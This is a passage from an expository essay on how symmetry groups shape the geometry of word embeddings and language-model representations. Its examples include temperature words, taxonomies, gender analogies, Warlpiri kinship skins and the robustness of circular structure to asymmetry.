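English usage suggests that the test would fail at the ends of the temperature scale, because people often mention opposites together, as in "hot and cold water" or, in science books, "freezing and boiling points". If "cold" is more strongly associated with "hot" than with "warm", changing the gaps between the words can't help, because "warm" always lies between the other two. Some of the words also have other senses, such as "cool" for approval and "hot" for spicy food. A language model can separate these by context, as it does with "May", but that would not remove the association in "hot and cold water", where both words have their ordinary sense.

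Opposites could even produce a ring. With invented associations of 0.5 for neighbours, 0.25 for words two steps apart and 0.125 for "cold" with "hot", the words "cold", "cool", "warm" and "hot" form an open curve. If phrases like "hot and cold" raised the last value to 0.5, the table would be exactly circulant, with two equal eigenvalues, and the words would form a square, as the seasons did. The statistics and the geometry would both have the symmetry of a four-step cycle, but the meaning wouldn't, because one step hotter than "hot" is not "cold".

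## Taxonomies and categories

A taxonomy has levels instead of a sequence. A robin is a bird, and a bird is an animal. Researchers who study these "is-a" relations often regard them as the main structure of meaning, which would make months and weekdays exceptions. Hierarchy covers most nouns, and it supports inference, since anything true of all birds is true of robins. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, by Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), argues that meaning is fundamentally hierarchical and that methods for interpreting language models should reflect this. Park, Choe and colleagues tested 957 categories, while Engels and colleagues found only two clear circles when they searched Mistral 7B. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because Park, Choe and colleagues started from a list of categories and Engels and colleagues searched without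 one.

### Vectors for categories

A language model's last step is to compute a vector for the context and take its inner product with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. A larger inner product makes the token a more probable continuation. Park and colleagues looked for a vector ℓ(animal) that, when added to the context vector, makes animal words more likely without changing any other odds, such as those of a bird word against a mammal word or of "dog" against "cat".

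If "dog" had a larger inner product with ℓ(animal) than "cat" did, adding ℓ(animal) would favour "dog" over "cat". So all animal words must have the same inner product with ℓ(animal). With a suitable choice of origin, all other words have an inner product of zero with it.

The same reasoning makes the levels of a hierarchy perpendicular. The difference ℓ(bird) − ℓ(animal) is the direction that separates birds from other animals. Adding ℓ(animal) must not affect that contrast, so

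ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(bird) − ℓ(animal)) = 0

The vector for birds is then the vector for animals plus a perpendicular part. Park and colleagues "whiten" the token vectors, which means changing coordinates so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. This changes the angles between vectors, and without it the right angles disappear.

Categories at the same level, such as mammals, birds and fish, should form a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four. The argument is that the model must be able to raise the probability of one category without changing the odds between the others, which is impossible if, for example, the vectors for three categories lie on a line. The simplex doesn't have to be regular.

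They tested these predictions on Gemma 2B with categories from WordNet, keeping the 593 noun and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and scored the rest against it, on a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0. For nouns, the remaining members scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the token vectors, the members' scores also fell to about 0. Results for verbs, and for nouns in Llama 3 8B, were similar.

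They also added the direction from "plant" to "animal" to the context vector. On average, this multiplied the odds of an animal word relative to a plant word by about 170. The average effect on the odds of mammals relative to reptiles was almost zero, but the standard deviation was large enough that the odds for individual pairs often changed by a factor of three or more. Adding the vector therefore changes the relative odds of different animals, which the definition rules out. The intervention also provides little evidence about how the model uses hierarchy, because it acts on the last step, where inner products alone determine the effect on the output.

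### Nonsense categories

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this geometry appears almost everywhere. The critics ran the original code on categories of emotions, on nonsense categories of unrelated objects, and even on random, untrained token vectors, and got similar right angles and simplices each time.

Their explanation is that whitening pushes token vectors towards being perpendicular, and that a high-dimensional space has room for this. Suppose the tokens a, b and c have perpendicular vectors of length 1. Let the average of the three represent a made-up category, and let a alone represent its subcategory. The average has an inner product of 1/3 with both a and itself, so subtracting it from a gives a vector perpendicular to the average, whatever the tokens mean. Gemma 2B has 2,048 dimensions for 256,000 tokens, so its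 token vectors can only be approximately perpendicular.

Park replied to such criticism on the same forum, agreeing that the original experiments lacked baselines and describing new ones. High dimension alone can't explain the result, because if two unrelated vectors have equal length and are perpendicular, their difference makes an angle of 45° or 135° with each. A right angle requires the child's vector to contain the parent's vector as a component. When the researchers replaced each category's parent with a random category, the angles were far from 90°.

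However, shared words can produce right angles, as the example with a, b and c shows. Shuffled token vectors also produced them. To remove this effect, Park and colleagues estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's words. The right angles then disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones.

This answers the criticism of the right angles better than it answers the criticism of the simplices. Almost any small set of vectors in 2,048 dimensions forms the corners of a simplex, so finding one is weak evidence of hierarchy. Sibling categories, such as mammals and birds, have similar vectors in the real model and nearly perpendicular ones after shuffling, which is better evidence.

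Nava and Wyart later repeated the right-angle test on Gemma and on embeddings they computed from their rule that association falls with distance in WordNet. Both gave angles close to 90°. The rule doesn't require a category vector to work without side effects, so co-occurrence may be enough to explain the pattern.

### Swapping the branches of a tree

A balanced tree has many symmetries. Suppose "dog" and "cat" are on one branch, "robin" and "wren" are on the other, and the associations have these invented values:

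| | dog | cat | robin | wren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| cat | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| robin | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| wren | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |

We can swap "dog" with "cat", swap "robin" with "wren", or exchange the two pairs. Combining these swaps gives a group of eight operations that leave the table unchanged and preserve which words are siblings.

The eigenvectors follow the tree:

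| Eigenvector (dog, cat, robin, wren) | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.8 | Nothing |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1.4 | The two branches |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0.4 | Dog from cat |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | 0.4 | Robin from wren |

Swapping the pairs turns the third eigenvector into the fourth, so they must have equal eigenvalues. After subtracting the average embedding, the four words form a stretched tetrahedron, in which siblings are 0.89 apart and words on different branches are 1.34 apart.

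This is the same group that acts on the four seasons. If we place the words around a square in the order dog, robin, cat, wren, siblings are at opposite corners, and the eight operations are the turns and flips of the square. The four words look like a tree because the association is stronger between opposite corners, and they would look like a ring if it were stronger between neighbouring corners. The invented corpus of equinoxes and solstices, which grouped spring with autumn and summer with winter, was therefore a small taxonomy. With more words, trees and rings have different groups. A tree with eight leaves and two branches at every fork has 128 symmetries, while a ring of eight has 16.

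Nava and Wyart studied trees that have two branches at every fork and include category words such as "bird" and "animal". They proved that the leading components go from coarse to fine if the association between words is positive and falls with distance in the tree. The first component depends only on a word's level. Of the rest, the largest separates the two main branches, and the leading components for splits further down are no larger.

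They tested this on trees of 15 words sampled from WordNet and measured how much the leading components of the real vectors overlapped with the predicted ones. The overlap was well above the overlap with shuffled labels in word embeddings and in Gemma 2B's output vectors, and the result held for many kinds of concept besides organisms.

The fitted rule gives a word an association of 1.97 with itself, and each step through the tree reduces the association to 29% of its previous value. Siblings are two steps apart and have an association of 0.17, while cousins are four steps apart and have an association of only 0.01. With these values, four leaves on their own would form an almost regular tetrahedron, with siblings only 4% closer together than cousins. Much of the visible hierarchy therefore depends on the category words that name the two branches. Adding them raises the eigenvalue for the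 difference between branches from 2.1 to 2.7, while the eigenvalues for differences within branches stay at 1.8.

### Broad distinctions first

In *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Development in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli trained simple linear networks to predict the properties of items, such as whether a canary can fly. To make the data hierarchical, they let each property pass down a tree, with a small chance of changing at each branch. The networks learned to distinguish broad categories before finer ones, as children tend to do.

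The order arises because, in their theory as in the simplified version of word2vec, the time it takes to learn a component is roughly inversely proportional to its strength. In the four-animal example, the model would learn to separate the branches about 3.5 times as fast as it learned to separate "dog" from "cat". Karkada and colleagues point out that Saxe and colleagues also got a circle when they trained a linear model on artificial data with periodic structure. So hierarchies and cycles don't need separate theories of learning, because in both cases the network learns the strongest components of its data.

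### Words that are fully interchangeable

If the members of a category are interchangeable, the group contains every rearrangement of them. Every word then has the same association *a* with itself, and every pair of different words has the same association *b*. Every eigenvector except the constant one has eigenvalue *a* − *b*, and any two words are √(2(*a* − *b*)) apart. The words therefore form a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three words.

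In *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, Du, He and Su (2026) reached the same shape without using co-occurrence. They analysed a "layer-peeled" model, which leaves out how the earlier layers work and lets the context and output vectors take any values up to a limit on their total size. They looked for the values that best predict the next word.

Du and colleagues give an example with the words "dog", "cat" and "rabbit". Three prompts describe a pet that barks, purrs or hops, and each makes one answer certain. A fourth gives no clue, so each answer has a probability of one third. Swapping any two animals gives the same four sets of probabilities in a different order. They proved that with this kind of symmetry, the best output vectors form a regular simplex, so the vectors for three words are 120° apart.

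The theorem also holds for smaller groups, provided that the group can take any ordered pair of different words to any other. Five words have 120 rearrangements, but a group of 20 is enough. For co-occurrence, an even smaller group can be enough. On a ring of three words, each word is next to both of the others, so shifts alone make all the associations equal. A regular simplex is therefore not enough to identify the group that produced it.

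In three open models, Du and colleagues compared the output vectors for "fork", "knife", "plate", "cup" and "glass" with a regular simplex, and describe the models' geometry as consistent with the theory. But unrelated vectors in a space with many dimensions are also about equally far apart, so a comparison with unrelated words would be useful. The kitchen words also aren't obviously interchangeable, since people often mention a knife and fork together.

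Full interchangeability puts a strict condition on the statistics, but it predicts only that all members are equally far apart. For the months, this prediction would leave out the calendar order.

### Lopsided trees

Real taxonomies rarely have branches of the same shape. In WordNet, the categories under "animal" include "chordate", "domestic animal" and "young", which differ in size and share members. Park and colleagues found these categories so unintuitive that they made their own word lists for some illustrations. Some categories also have more than one parent, so WordNet isn't strictly a tree.

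Nava and Wyart got regular trees by giving each word a single parent, leaving out ambiguous words, and sampling two children at every fork. These choices create symmetry that the full taxonomy lacks. If association depends only on distance, every regular sample is symmetric under swaps, even if the tree it comes from is irregular. The results support the distance rule, but they don't show that the taxonomy as a whole has the symmetry. Nava and Wyart treat irregular trees as distorted versions of regular ones, in which the separation into splits is no longer exact.

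An irregular tree can still follow its distance rule when most of its symmetries fail, which is not true of the months. Distance is therefore the more general explanation for taxonomies. Symmetry also predicts equal eigenvalues, but only where branches match.

It's also unclear how strong the symmetry is in the sampled trees. Nava and Wyart show that the average association falls smoothly with distance, but they don't report R².

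### Robins and penguins

Members of a category also differ in how typical they are. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people consider robins very good examples of birds and penguins poor ones. People are also quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is. If the members of a category were interchangeable, these differences wouldn't exist.

Suppose we replace "wren" with "penguin" in the four-word example and lower the association with "robin" from 0.6 to 0.3. The two branches no longer match, so the equal eigenvalues split into 0.4 and 0.7. The constant eigenvector becomes (2, 2, 1, 1), and the one that separates the branches becomes (1, 1, −2, −2). As with the uneven seasons, R² stays high, at 0.96, or 0.78 without the diagonal.

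In this table, we can still swap "robin" and "penguin". Real text probably breaks that symmetry too, because "penguin" is likely to appear near words like "seal" and "ice", and "robin" near words like "garden".

Typicality is also a problem for Park and colleagues' definition, under which "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog". They expect trained models to meet this condition only approximately, with members scattered around a common value. If the scatter followed people's ratings of typicality, it would be part of the meaning and not just noise. It isn't obvious whether training on text would give typical members higher or lower values, since writers have more reason to point out that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is.

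### When similarity has a direction

Even a perfectly regular tree can't represent every judgment of similarity. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), Amos Tversky reported that people considered North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. Tversky explained this by comparing features. If A and B are the features of objects a and b, and f measures how important a set of features is, then

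similarity of a to b = θ f(shared features) − α f(features of a only) − β f(features of b only)

When α is larger than β, the features of *a* have more weight. People probably know more about China, so its extra features reduce the similarity more when China comes first.

M* can't express this because it is a symmetric matrix, meaning that M*(x, y) always equals M*(y, x). This kind of symmetry is different from invariance under a group. Inner products and distances between embeddings have the same limitation. The raw counts do contain a direction, since "bird" is probably more common near "penguin" than "penguin" is near "bird", because "bird" is the more common word. But M* removes this difference by correcting for how common each word is. Language models can recover a direction in other ways, since they process words in order and can use different vectors for input and output.

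The relation between category vectors is also asymmetric, although their inner product is symmetric. If ℓ(bird) is ℓ(animal) plus a perpendicular part, then ℓ(bird) is longer and contains all of ℓ(animal), while ℓ(animal) contains only part of ℓ(bird). This matches the "is-a" relation, since every bird is an animal but not every animal is a bird.

The swaps preserve this relation but never move a word along it. They can take "robin" to "dog" and "bird" to "mammal", but no swap takes "robin" to "bird", because each level of the tree is a separate orbit. For the months, by contrast, moving every month to the one that comes next is an operation of the group.

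## Word pairs, kinship and other relations

A relation between words can belong to a group only if we can undo it. The simplest examples are pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "cat" and "cats", where swapping the two words twice puts them back. The step from "robin" to "bird" doesn't qualify, because "wren" also leads to "bird" and an inverse would have to send "bird" back to both.

### Flipping attributes

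A swap and the do-nothing operation form a group of two elements. The words "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" have two such swaps. Flipping gender swaps "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman", while flipping royalty swaps "king" with "man" and "queen" with "woman". Doing both takes "king" to "woman". These three operations and the do-nothing operation form a group of four elements, the product of two two-element groups. Ten independent attributes of this kind would give 1,024 operations.

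As with Palmer's colour operations, every irrep is one-dimensional. Each is a pattern of plus and minus signs. For the four words, there are three patterns besides the constant one:

| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royalty | − | − | + | + |
| Gender | − | + | − | + |
| Product of the two | + | − | − | + |

If the statistics are invariant under both flips, these patterns are the eigenvectors. This symmetry alone doesn't explain the best-known fact about word embeddings, that king − man + woman lands close to queen, forming a parallelogram. The royalty and gender patterns fit this sum, but the product pattern doesn't, because its signs give −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 for the sum and +1 for "queen". The parallelogram appears only if the product pattern has a small eigenvalue.

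*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* gives a reason why it would. Korchinski and colleagues assume that each attribute affects a word's company independently, by multiplying the ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence by a factor of its own:

P(x, y)/P(x)P(y) = F_royalty(x, y) × F_gender(x, y) × …

If both values of an attribute are equally common, its factor is 1 + s for two words that share a value and 1 − s for two that don't, where s measures the attribute's strength. Taking the logarithm turns the product of these factors into a sum, so the difference between the log associations of "king" and "man" with any given word depends only on whether that word is royal. The difference between "queen" and "woman" is the same, so embeddings that reproduce the logarithms form an exact parallelogram.

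With s = 0.5 for both attributes, the eigenvalues are:

| Table that the embeddings reproduce | Royalty | Gender | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| M* | 1.97 | 1.97 | 0.14 |
| Logarithm of the ratio | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 |

With all the components included, the word nearest to king − man + woman is "queen" for M* and the logarithm. For the plain ratio, "king" and "woman" tie for nearest. In Korchinski and colleagues' Wikipedia experiments, embeddings built from logarithms also beat those built from ratios on a benchmark of 19,544 analogies.

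### Analogies without the symmetry

The parallelogram can hold even when the flips are not symmetries. Suppose one word in four in running text is plural and s is 0.6. The model then gives a ratio of 1.6 for two plurals, 0.8 for a plural with a singular and 1.07 for two singulars. Singular, the more common value, has weaker associations because every word's ratios must average to 1 over the text. Exchanging singular with plural changes the table, so the statistics are not invariant under the flip. But the logarithm of each ratio is still a sum of one term per attribute, so the analogy remains exact.

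The symmetry can also hold when the parallelogram doesn't. Suppose the attributes interact, so that two words get an extra boost whenever they agree on both royalty and gender or on neither. Flipping either attribute preserves this rule, so the group still acts without changing the statistics. But the boost strengthens the product pattern, which distorts the parallelogram. Karkada and colleagues accordingly describe the analogy result as being about weakly correlated attributes, and contrast it with their own result about shifts.

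Missing words are also evidence against the group explanation. Most English nouns have no feminine partner. Korchinski and colleagues ran a simulation with 12 attributes and kept a random 15% of the 4,096 possible words, which removed over 97% of the co-occurrence table. Flipping one attribute of a remaining word then usually gave a word that had been removed, yet the analogies still worked.

Another version of the model handles words like "table" better by giving each attribute a third, neutral value. Flipping gender leaves "table" unchanged, so invariance requires "table" to be equally associated with "king" and "queen". The contrast between the two gendered values keeps the same eigenvalue, 2s for a single attribute.

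Analogies, like the circle of months, survive the deletion of the most obvious evidence. When Korchinski and colleagues reset the entries for pairs such as "king" and "queen" in the Wikipedia table, accuracy barely fell. In the symmetric version of their model, this deletion preserves the symmetry under every flip, so the patterns stay the same and their eigenvalues shift only slightly.

So the group explains the plus and minus patterns, and independence explains the analogies. Korchinski and colleagues tested the analogies on real text but didn't report how much real counts change under a flip.

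### Relations with no way back

"Mother of" can't belong to a group because it has no inverse. Siblings have the same mother, so no operation can lead from her back to a single child. "Capital of" comes closer, since we can undo it for most countries (South Africa, with three capitals, is an exception), but we can't repeat it, because a city like Paris has no capital. Swapping France and Paris does form a two-element group, but that group doesn't distinguish the country from its capital.

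Researchers ran into this problem when they built models of knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as "Paris, capital of, France". Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *RotatE*, treated every relation as a rotation. The model represents a person or place as a list of points in a plane, and a relation turns each point by its own fixed angle. *RatE* (2020), which proposes a modified model, writes the score of a fact as

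−‖h ∘ r − t‖

where h and t are the two entities, r is the relation, every entry of r is a complex number of length 1, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. A fact scores best when the rotation takes h exactly to t.

Rotations suit some relations well. Reversing a rotation gives the inverse relation, so if "parent of" is a rotation, "child of" can be the same rotation backwards. For a relation that holds in both directions, such as "married to", applying the rotation twice must lead back to the start, so every angle is 0° or 180° and the relation is again a pattern of plus and minus signs. Sun and colleagues reported that their model predicted missing facts significantly better than earlier models.

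However, a rotation can't take two different points to the same point, so if it takes two siblings exactly to their mother, the siblings must have the same vector. In practice the right answer only has to score higher than the wrong ones, so a trained model can give siblings similar vectors that the rotation takes approximately to their mother. The order of these rotations also doesn't matter, because their angles add up to the same total. If "mother of" and "father of" are both rotations of this kind, a person's mother's father and father's mother land on the same point.

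### Marriage rules that form a group

Kinship does form a group in many Aboriginal Australian societies, where everyone belongs to one of four or eight named categories. Anthropologists call these categories sections and subsections, and people often call them skins. A person's skin determines the skin of a suitable spouse, and the parents' skins determine the child's. "Mother of" has an inverse here because it acts on skins instead of individuals. Siblings share a skin, and people with the same skin have mothers with the same skin.

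Four-section systems are often called Kariera systems, after a people of Western Australia. *'Him makeum walk straight'* (Dekker, 2021) describes one that the Alyawarr people use. Going from mother to child twice leads back to the original section, and so does going from father to child twice. Together with the step to a spouse and the operation that changes nothing, these two steps form the same group of four as the flips of gender and royalty.

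The Warlpiri have eight skins, with names that begin with N for women and J for men. The solution to a puzzle from a linguistics contest for school students, NACLO's *Warlpiri Kinship Groups* (2013), yields the full set of rules:

| Woman | Her husband | Her daughters |
|---|---|---|
| Nakamarra | Japaljarri | Nungarrayi |
| Nungarrayi | Jangala | Nampijinpa |
| Nampijinpa | Japangardi | Napanangka |
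| Napanangka | Jupurrula | Nakamarra |
| Napaljarri | Jakamarra | Napurrula |
| Napurrula | Japanangka | Napangardi |
| Napangardi | Jampijinpa | Nangala |
| Nangala | Jungarrayi | Napaljarri |

A Nakamarra woman's mother is a Napanangka, whose father is a Japangardi. The woman's father is a Jupurrula, whose mother is a Napaljarri. Her mother's father and her father's mother therefore belong to different skins, so the order of the steps matters. The eight operations form the group of rotations and reflections of a square. Dekker compared this system with four alternatives based on other eight-element groups. Only the actual system makes marriage between skins reciprocal and puts a person's four grandparents in four different skins.

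The mathematician André Weil began this kind of analysis in 1949, in an appendix to a book on kinship by the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. Stony Brook University's *A non-commutative marriage system in the South Pacific* explains the argument. Weil gave each permitted marriage a type. If a couple's marriage has type X, their son's marriage has type f(X) and their daughter's has type g(X). Both f and g must be permutations, since otherwise some types would die out. If a man may marry his mother's brother's daughter, as the Murngin of northern Australia allow, then the order in which f and g are applied can't matter. For a brother and sister born to a marriage of type X, the brother's daughter marries in type g(f(X)) and the sister's son in type f(g(X)), and these cousins can marry each other only if the types are equal.

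The Warlpiri rules don't meet this condition. A Jakamarra man's mother's brother's daughter is a Napangardi, and he should marry a Napaljarri.

When the order of steps between relatives matters, the steps themselves are not symmetries of the rules. Moving every skin from mother to child takes the married pair Nakamarra and Japaljarri to Nungarrayi and Jupurrula, who can't marry. A relabelling that preserves every marriage and line of descent can move four skins one step forward along their maternal cycle only if it moves the other four one step back. Another such relabelling exchanges the two maternal cycles, swapping Nakamarra with Napaljarri, Nungarrayi with Napurrula and so on. Eight relabellings preserve the rules, including the one that changes nothing. They form a second copy of the same group, much as the transpositions and inversions of chords have the same structure as the PLR group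 but act differently. These eight relabellings are the operations to test on text. If M* were invariant under them, the eight names would have three coordinates with plus and minus patterns, and two planes in which the names form a pair of squares.

No one seems to have measured how often skin names appear together in text. In *Generic Terms for Subsections ('Skins') in Australia*, McConvell and Ponsonnet studied the words for "skin" itself in about 45 languages, but they didn't collect data on usage. In one collection of Dalabon speech, they found that people used the word mainly to discuss spouses or potential spouses. The Alyawarra kinship records used in machine-learning research list which kin term each person uses for others, so they can't supply co-occurrence counts.

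In practice, people also depart from the rules. Denham and White (2005), in *Multiple Measures of Alyawarra Kinship*, focused on discrepancies between what people did and what they told anthropologists about descent, marriage and kinship. McConvell and Ponsonnet note that some people have two suitable skins to marry into instead of one, in which case "spouse of" is no longer a single operation. Text about real families would probably reflect these departures, so any symmetry would be approximate.

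### Swapping words in a dataset

Swapping words can also be a symmetry of a task. In *Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry*, Akyürek and Andreas (2022) start from a lexicon that gives every symbol a type and lists which symbols have equivalent meanings, such as the word "yellow" and the code for yellow in an image. They prove that if whether an example is correct depends only on these types and equivalences, then any replacement of symbols that preserves both keeps correct examples correct.

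For instance, suppose a picture contains one green object and the question is how many green objects it contains. Swapping green and yellow in both the question and the picture leaves the answer at one. Replacing green with yellow while leaving yellow unchanged can make that answer wrong, because the picture may already contain a yellow object. This replacement has no inverse because it merges two colours.

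Akyürek and Andreas created extra training examples with swaps. In their visual test, the cubes in the training pictures had four colours and the cylinders had four others, and the test pictures exchanged the two sets of colours. Swapping raised a transformer's accuracy from 73.3% to 85.9%. One-way replacement reached 84.4%, so most of the gain didn't depend on a true symmetry. Swapping helped more with counting, where it reached 80.1% against 76.7% for replacement. On a second test, translating sentences into logical formulas, both methods raised accuracy from 0.66 to 0.81, while specialised systems reached 0.98 or more.

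Both datasets are computer-generated, which makes swapping safer than it would be in ordinary text. The theorem also concerns which examples are correct, not how common they are. One generated sentence, "The bun hunted Emma", was made from a sentence about a teacher. It is well formed and has a clear logical formula, but swapping "bun" with "teacher" would hardly preserve the co-occurrence counts of English.

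The framework can also include other relations. If the lexicon records that cats are mammals and turtles are reptiles, swapping "cats" with "turtles" requires swapping "mammals" with "reptiles" too. This is the same exchange of branches as in the taxonomies.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, July 2026) connects symmetries of this kind to training. The paper allows exactly those relabellings of a vocabulary that preserve a chosen relation between its tokens. If the relation consists of three separate pairs, we can reorder the pairs and flip each one, which gives 48 of the 720 possible relabellings of six tokens.

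Musat and colleagues proved that, for a class of artificial tasks with such symmetries, a transformer's weights have a small subspace that training never leaves if it starts there. Within this subspace, attention can only match a token with itself or with its partner. The matrix that swaps partners is its own inverse, like the flip of gender. They didn't prove that training from an ordinary starting point leads to this subspace, though their experiments suggest that it does.

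The number of relabellings that preserve a relation depends on how much the relation records. Akyürek and Andreas point out that any task fits their definition if every word has its own type, but then no two words can be swapped. Natural language lies somewhere between that extreme and the three tidy pairs. For example, "king" and "queen" can be swapped if the relation records only gender, but not if it also records which of them moves one square at a time in chess.

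## How the cases compare, and how much asymmetry the explanation can bear

The table sets each family against the four tests. A blank means that no one seems to have published a measurement.

| Family | Group | Meaning preserved? | Statistics (R²) | Geometry | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 12 shifts | Yes | 0.87 | Circles, nearly equal steps | Models read the month from the circle; one adds in base 10 |
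| Weekdays | 7 shifts | Order yes, working week no | | Circle, steps of 44–60° | As for months |
| Chords | 24 transpositions and inversions | Transposition yes, inversion partly | 0.82 | Circle of fifths | One model uses key; rotation untested |
| Hues | Rotations | Order only | | Uneven loop | Models use colour vectors; rotation untested |
| Compass directions | 4 quarter turns | Yes | | | Accuracy depends on orientation |
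| Stars | Rotations of a sphere | Yes | 0.49 (activations) | Sphere and higher harmonics | |
| Years | None (partial shifts) | Yes, away from the ends | | Open curve | Models use the curve's directions |
| Temperature words | None (partial shifts) | Order only | | Curve | |
| Regular taxonomies | Branch swaps | Yes, apart from typicality | | Coarse splits, then fine ones | |
| Gender, number and so on | Flips | Where a word has a partner | | Parallelograms | Models use them in relational tasks |
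| Warlpiri skin names | 8 relabellings | Yes | | | |

The statistics column has only three numbers. The number for chords comes from musical scores and the number for stars comes from a model's activations, so the months are the only family of words with an R² measured in ordinary text. Most of the blanks would be easy to fill, since counting weekdays or compass words in Wikipedia takes no more work than counting months.

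### The average and the remainder

No measured table is exactly symmetric, so the explanation is useful only if its predictions survive some asymmetry. We can split any table into two parts, M* = A + E. The first part is the group average that Storan and colleagues use to compute R²,

A(x, y) = (1/|G|) Σ_g M*(g·x, g·y)

where |G| is the number of operations in the group. The second part, E, is whatever remains. The theorem holds exactly for A, and two standard results limit how much adding E can change.

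Let ‖E‖ be the largest eigenvalue of E, ignoring its sign. Weyl's inequality (named after Hermann Weyl, not the André Weil of the marriage rules) states that adding E moves each eigenvalue by at most ‖E‖. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits the angle θ by which the plane of a sine and cosine pair can tilt:

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / δ

Here δ is the gap between the pair's eigenvalue in A and the nearest eigenvalue of M* that belongs to a different component. A circle therefore survives if the remainder is small compared with the gap. Karkada and colleagues use these theorems to explain why the months stayed in a circle after their associations with each other were deleted.

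The theorems limit how far the plane can move, but they don't guarantee that its two eigenvalues stay equal. Because there is no gap between the two, even a tiny remainder can split them, which turns the circle into a slight ellipse.

### A week with a weekend

To see the sizes involved, take seven days with invented associations of 1 for a day with itself, 0.5 for neighbours, 0.1 for days two apart and −0.1 for days three apart. The eigenvalues of the three pairs of waves are

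λ_k = 1 + cos(51.4°k) + 0.2 cos(102.9°k) − 0.2 cos(154.3°k)

which gives 1.76, 0.47 and 0.27 for one, two and three cycles a week.

To model a weekend, we add 0.2 × u(x)u(y) to every entry, where u is 5/7 for Saturday and Sunday and −2/7 for the other days, so that it sums to zero. The association between Saturday and Sunday rises from 0.50 to 0.60. The associations between Friday and Saturday and between Sunday and Monday fall to 0.46, while those between neighbouring working days rise to 0.52.

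The leading pair of eigenvalues splits into 1.76 and 1.96. The axis through the middle of the weekend tilts by 5.5° because it mixes slightly with the faster waves. The other axis doesn't move, because the weekend effect is unchanged when we reflect the week about the point between Saturday and Sunday. The circle becomes an ellipse about 5% longer than it is wide. With ‖E‖ = 0.21 and δ = 1.30, the Davis–Kahan bound on the tilt is 9.5°.

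Raising the weekend effect from 0.2 to 1.5 gives Saturday and Sunday an association of 1.27, while Friday and Saturday have only 0.19. The leading eigenvalue becomes 3.59 and its partner is still 1.76. In the plane of these two components, the step from Sunday to Monday is almost four times as long as the step from Monday to Tuesday. The days still form a closed loop in calendar order, but the weekend is well separated from the working week.

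This badly distorted week has an R² of 0.80 (0.64 without the diagonal), close to the 0.82 for Bach's chords. Its R² is so high partly because the group average absorbs some of the weekend effect. A high R² therefore doesn't guarantee equal steps, and we also need to check the spacing and the eigenvalues. The months do better on both than this week. With the values used here, a factor of about 0.7 would stretch the ring by a fifth, as in Llama's weekdays, and R² would still be 0.93.

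Weaker circles are less protected from asymmetry because small eigenvalues are closer together. In the example with the mild weekend, the bound allows the twice-a-week plane to tilt by 62°, although the axis that moves tilts by only 8°. The Bach chords show the same decline. Storan and colleagues measured how much of each leading plane belongs to a single irrep and got 0.96, 0.87 and 0.66 for the first three planes, where a random plane would score 0.17. When they varied how many neighbouring chords count as co-occurring, the angles and irreps hardly changed in the first two planes but changed somewhat in the third, and the eigenvalues changed more.

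### Seven models of one sky

The star study gives a rough idea of how much asymmetry in real activations the pattern can withstand. Storan and colleagues scored seven language models on the same 188 objects. The angle between two objects explained between 40% and 58% of the variance in their inner products in the five models with clearly ordered harmonics, 24% in the borderline Mixtral-8x22B, and 7% in gpt-oss-120b. The pattern seems to break down when the angle explains somewhere between 24% and 40% of the variance.

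These values are far below the 0.87 for the months, perhaps partly because of the size of the family. If the remainder is random noise, ‖E‖ grows roughly with the square root of the number of words, while the leading eigenvalues of A grow in proportion to the number of words. A large family can therefore keep its shape with a lower R² than a small one. A remainder like the weekend effect distorts the shape more than random noise does, because it acts in a single direction.

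Seven models are too few to set a threshold. The released activations contain only the 16 largest components, which removes much of the noise before the analysis. The R² and the order of the harmonics both come from the same table of inner products, so some agreement between them is unavoidable.

### How much the group leaves free

A group explains more if it leaves fewer numbers to fit. Invariance reduces 78 separate entries to 7 free values for the months, and 300 to 19 for the chords. If the entries were pure noise, averaging would still explain roughly (free values − 1)/(entries − 1) of the variance, which is 8% for the months and 6% for the chords. The measured shares of variance are far higher, so the number of free values doesn't account for them.

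Small families provide a much weaker test. Quarter turns leave 3 of the 10 entries independent for the four compass words, and noise would give an R² of about 0.22. The flips of gender and royalty leave 4 of the 10 entries independent for "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", and noise would give about 0.33. A high R² for four words would mean little unless it recurred across many sets of four.

The partial symmetry of a list can constrain its table of associations more tightly, in proportion, than the symmetry of the months does. The table for a hundred years has 5,050 distinct entries, but only 100 of them are free if association depends only on the gap between years. This should be awkward for anyone who considers groups the essential part of the explanation, since the list has no group of shifts.

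### What was known beforehand

A small number of free values is less impressive if researchers chose the group to match a shape they had already seen. The circle of months, the circle of fifths and the sphere of stars were all known before Storan and colleagues derived them. The choice of group was still fairly constrained, because the calendar supplies the twelve shifts and music theorists had described transposition and inversion long before anyone trained chord embeddings. The theory could also have failed the comparison with rival groupings of the chords.

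The star and chord cases are weaker in their choice of text. The star guides were filtered for the pattern the theory needs, and the 371 chorales come from one composer with a consistent style.

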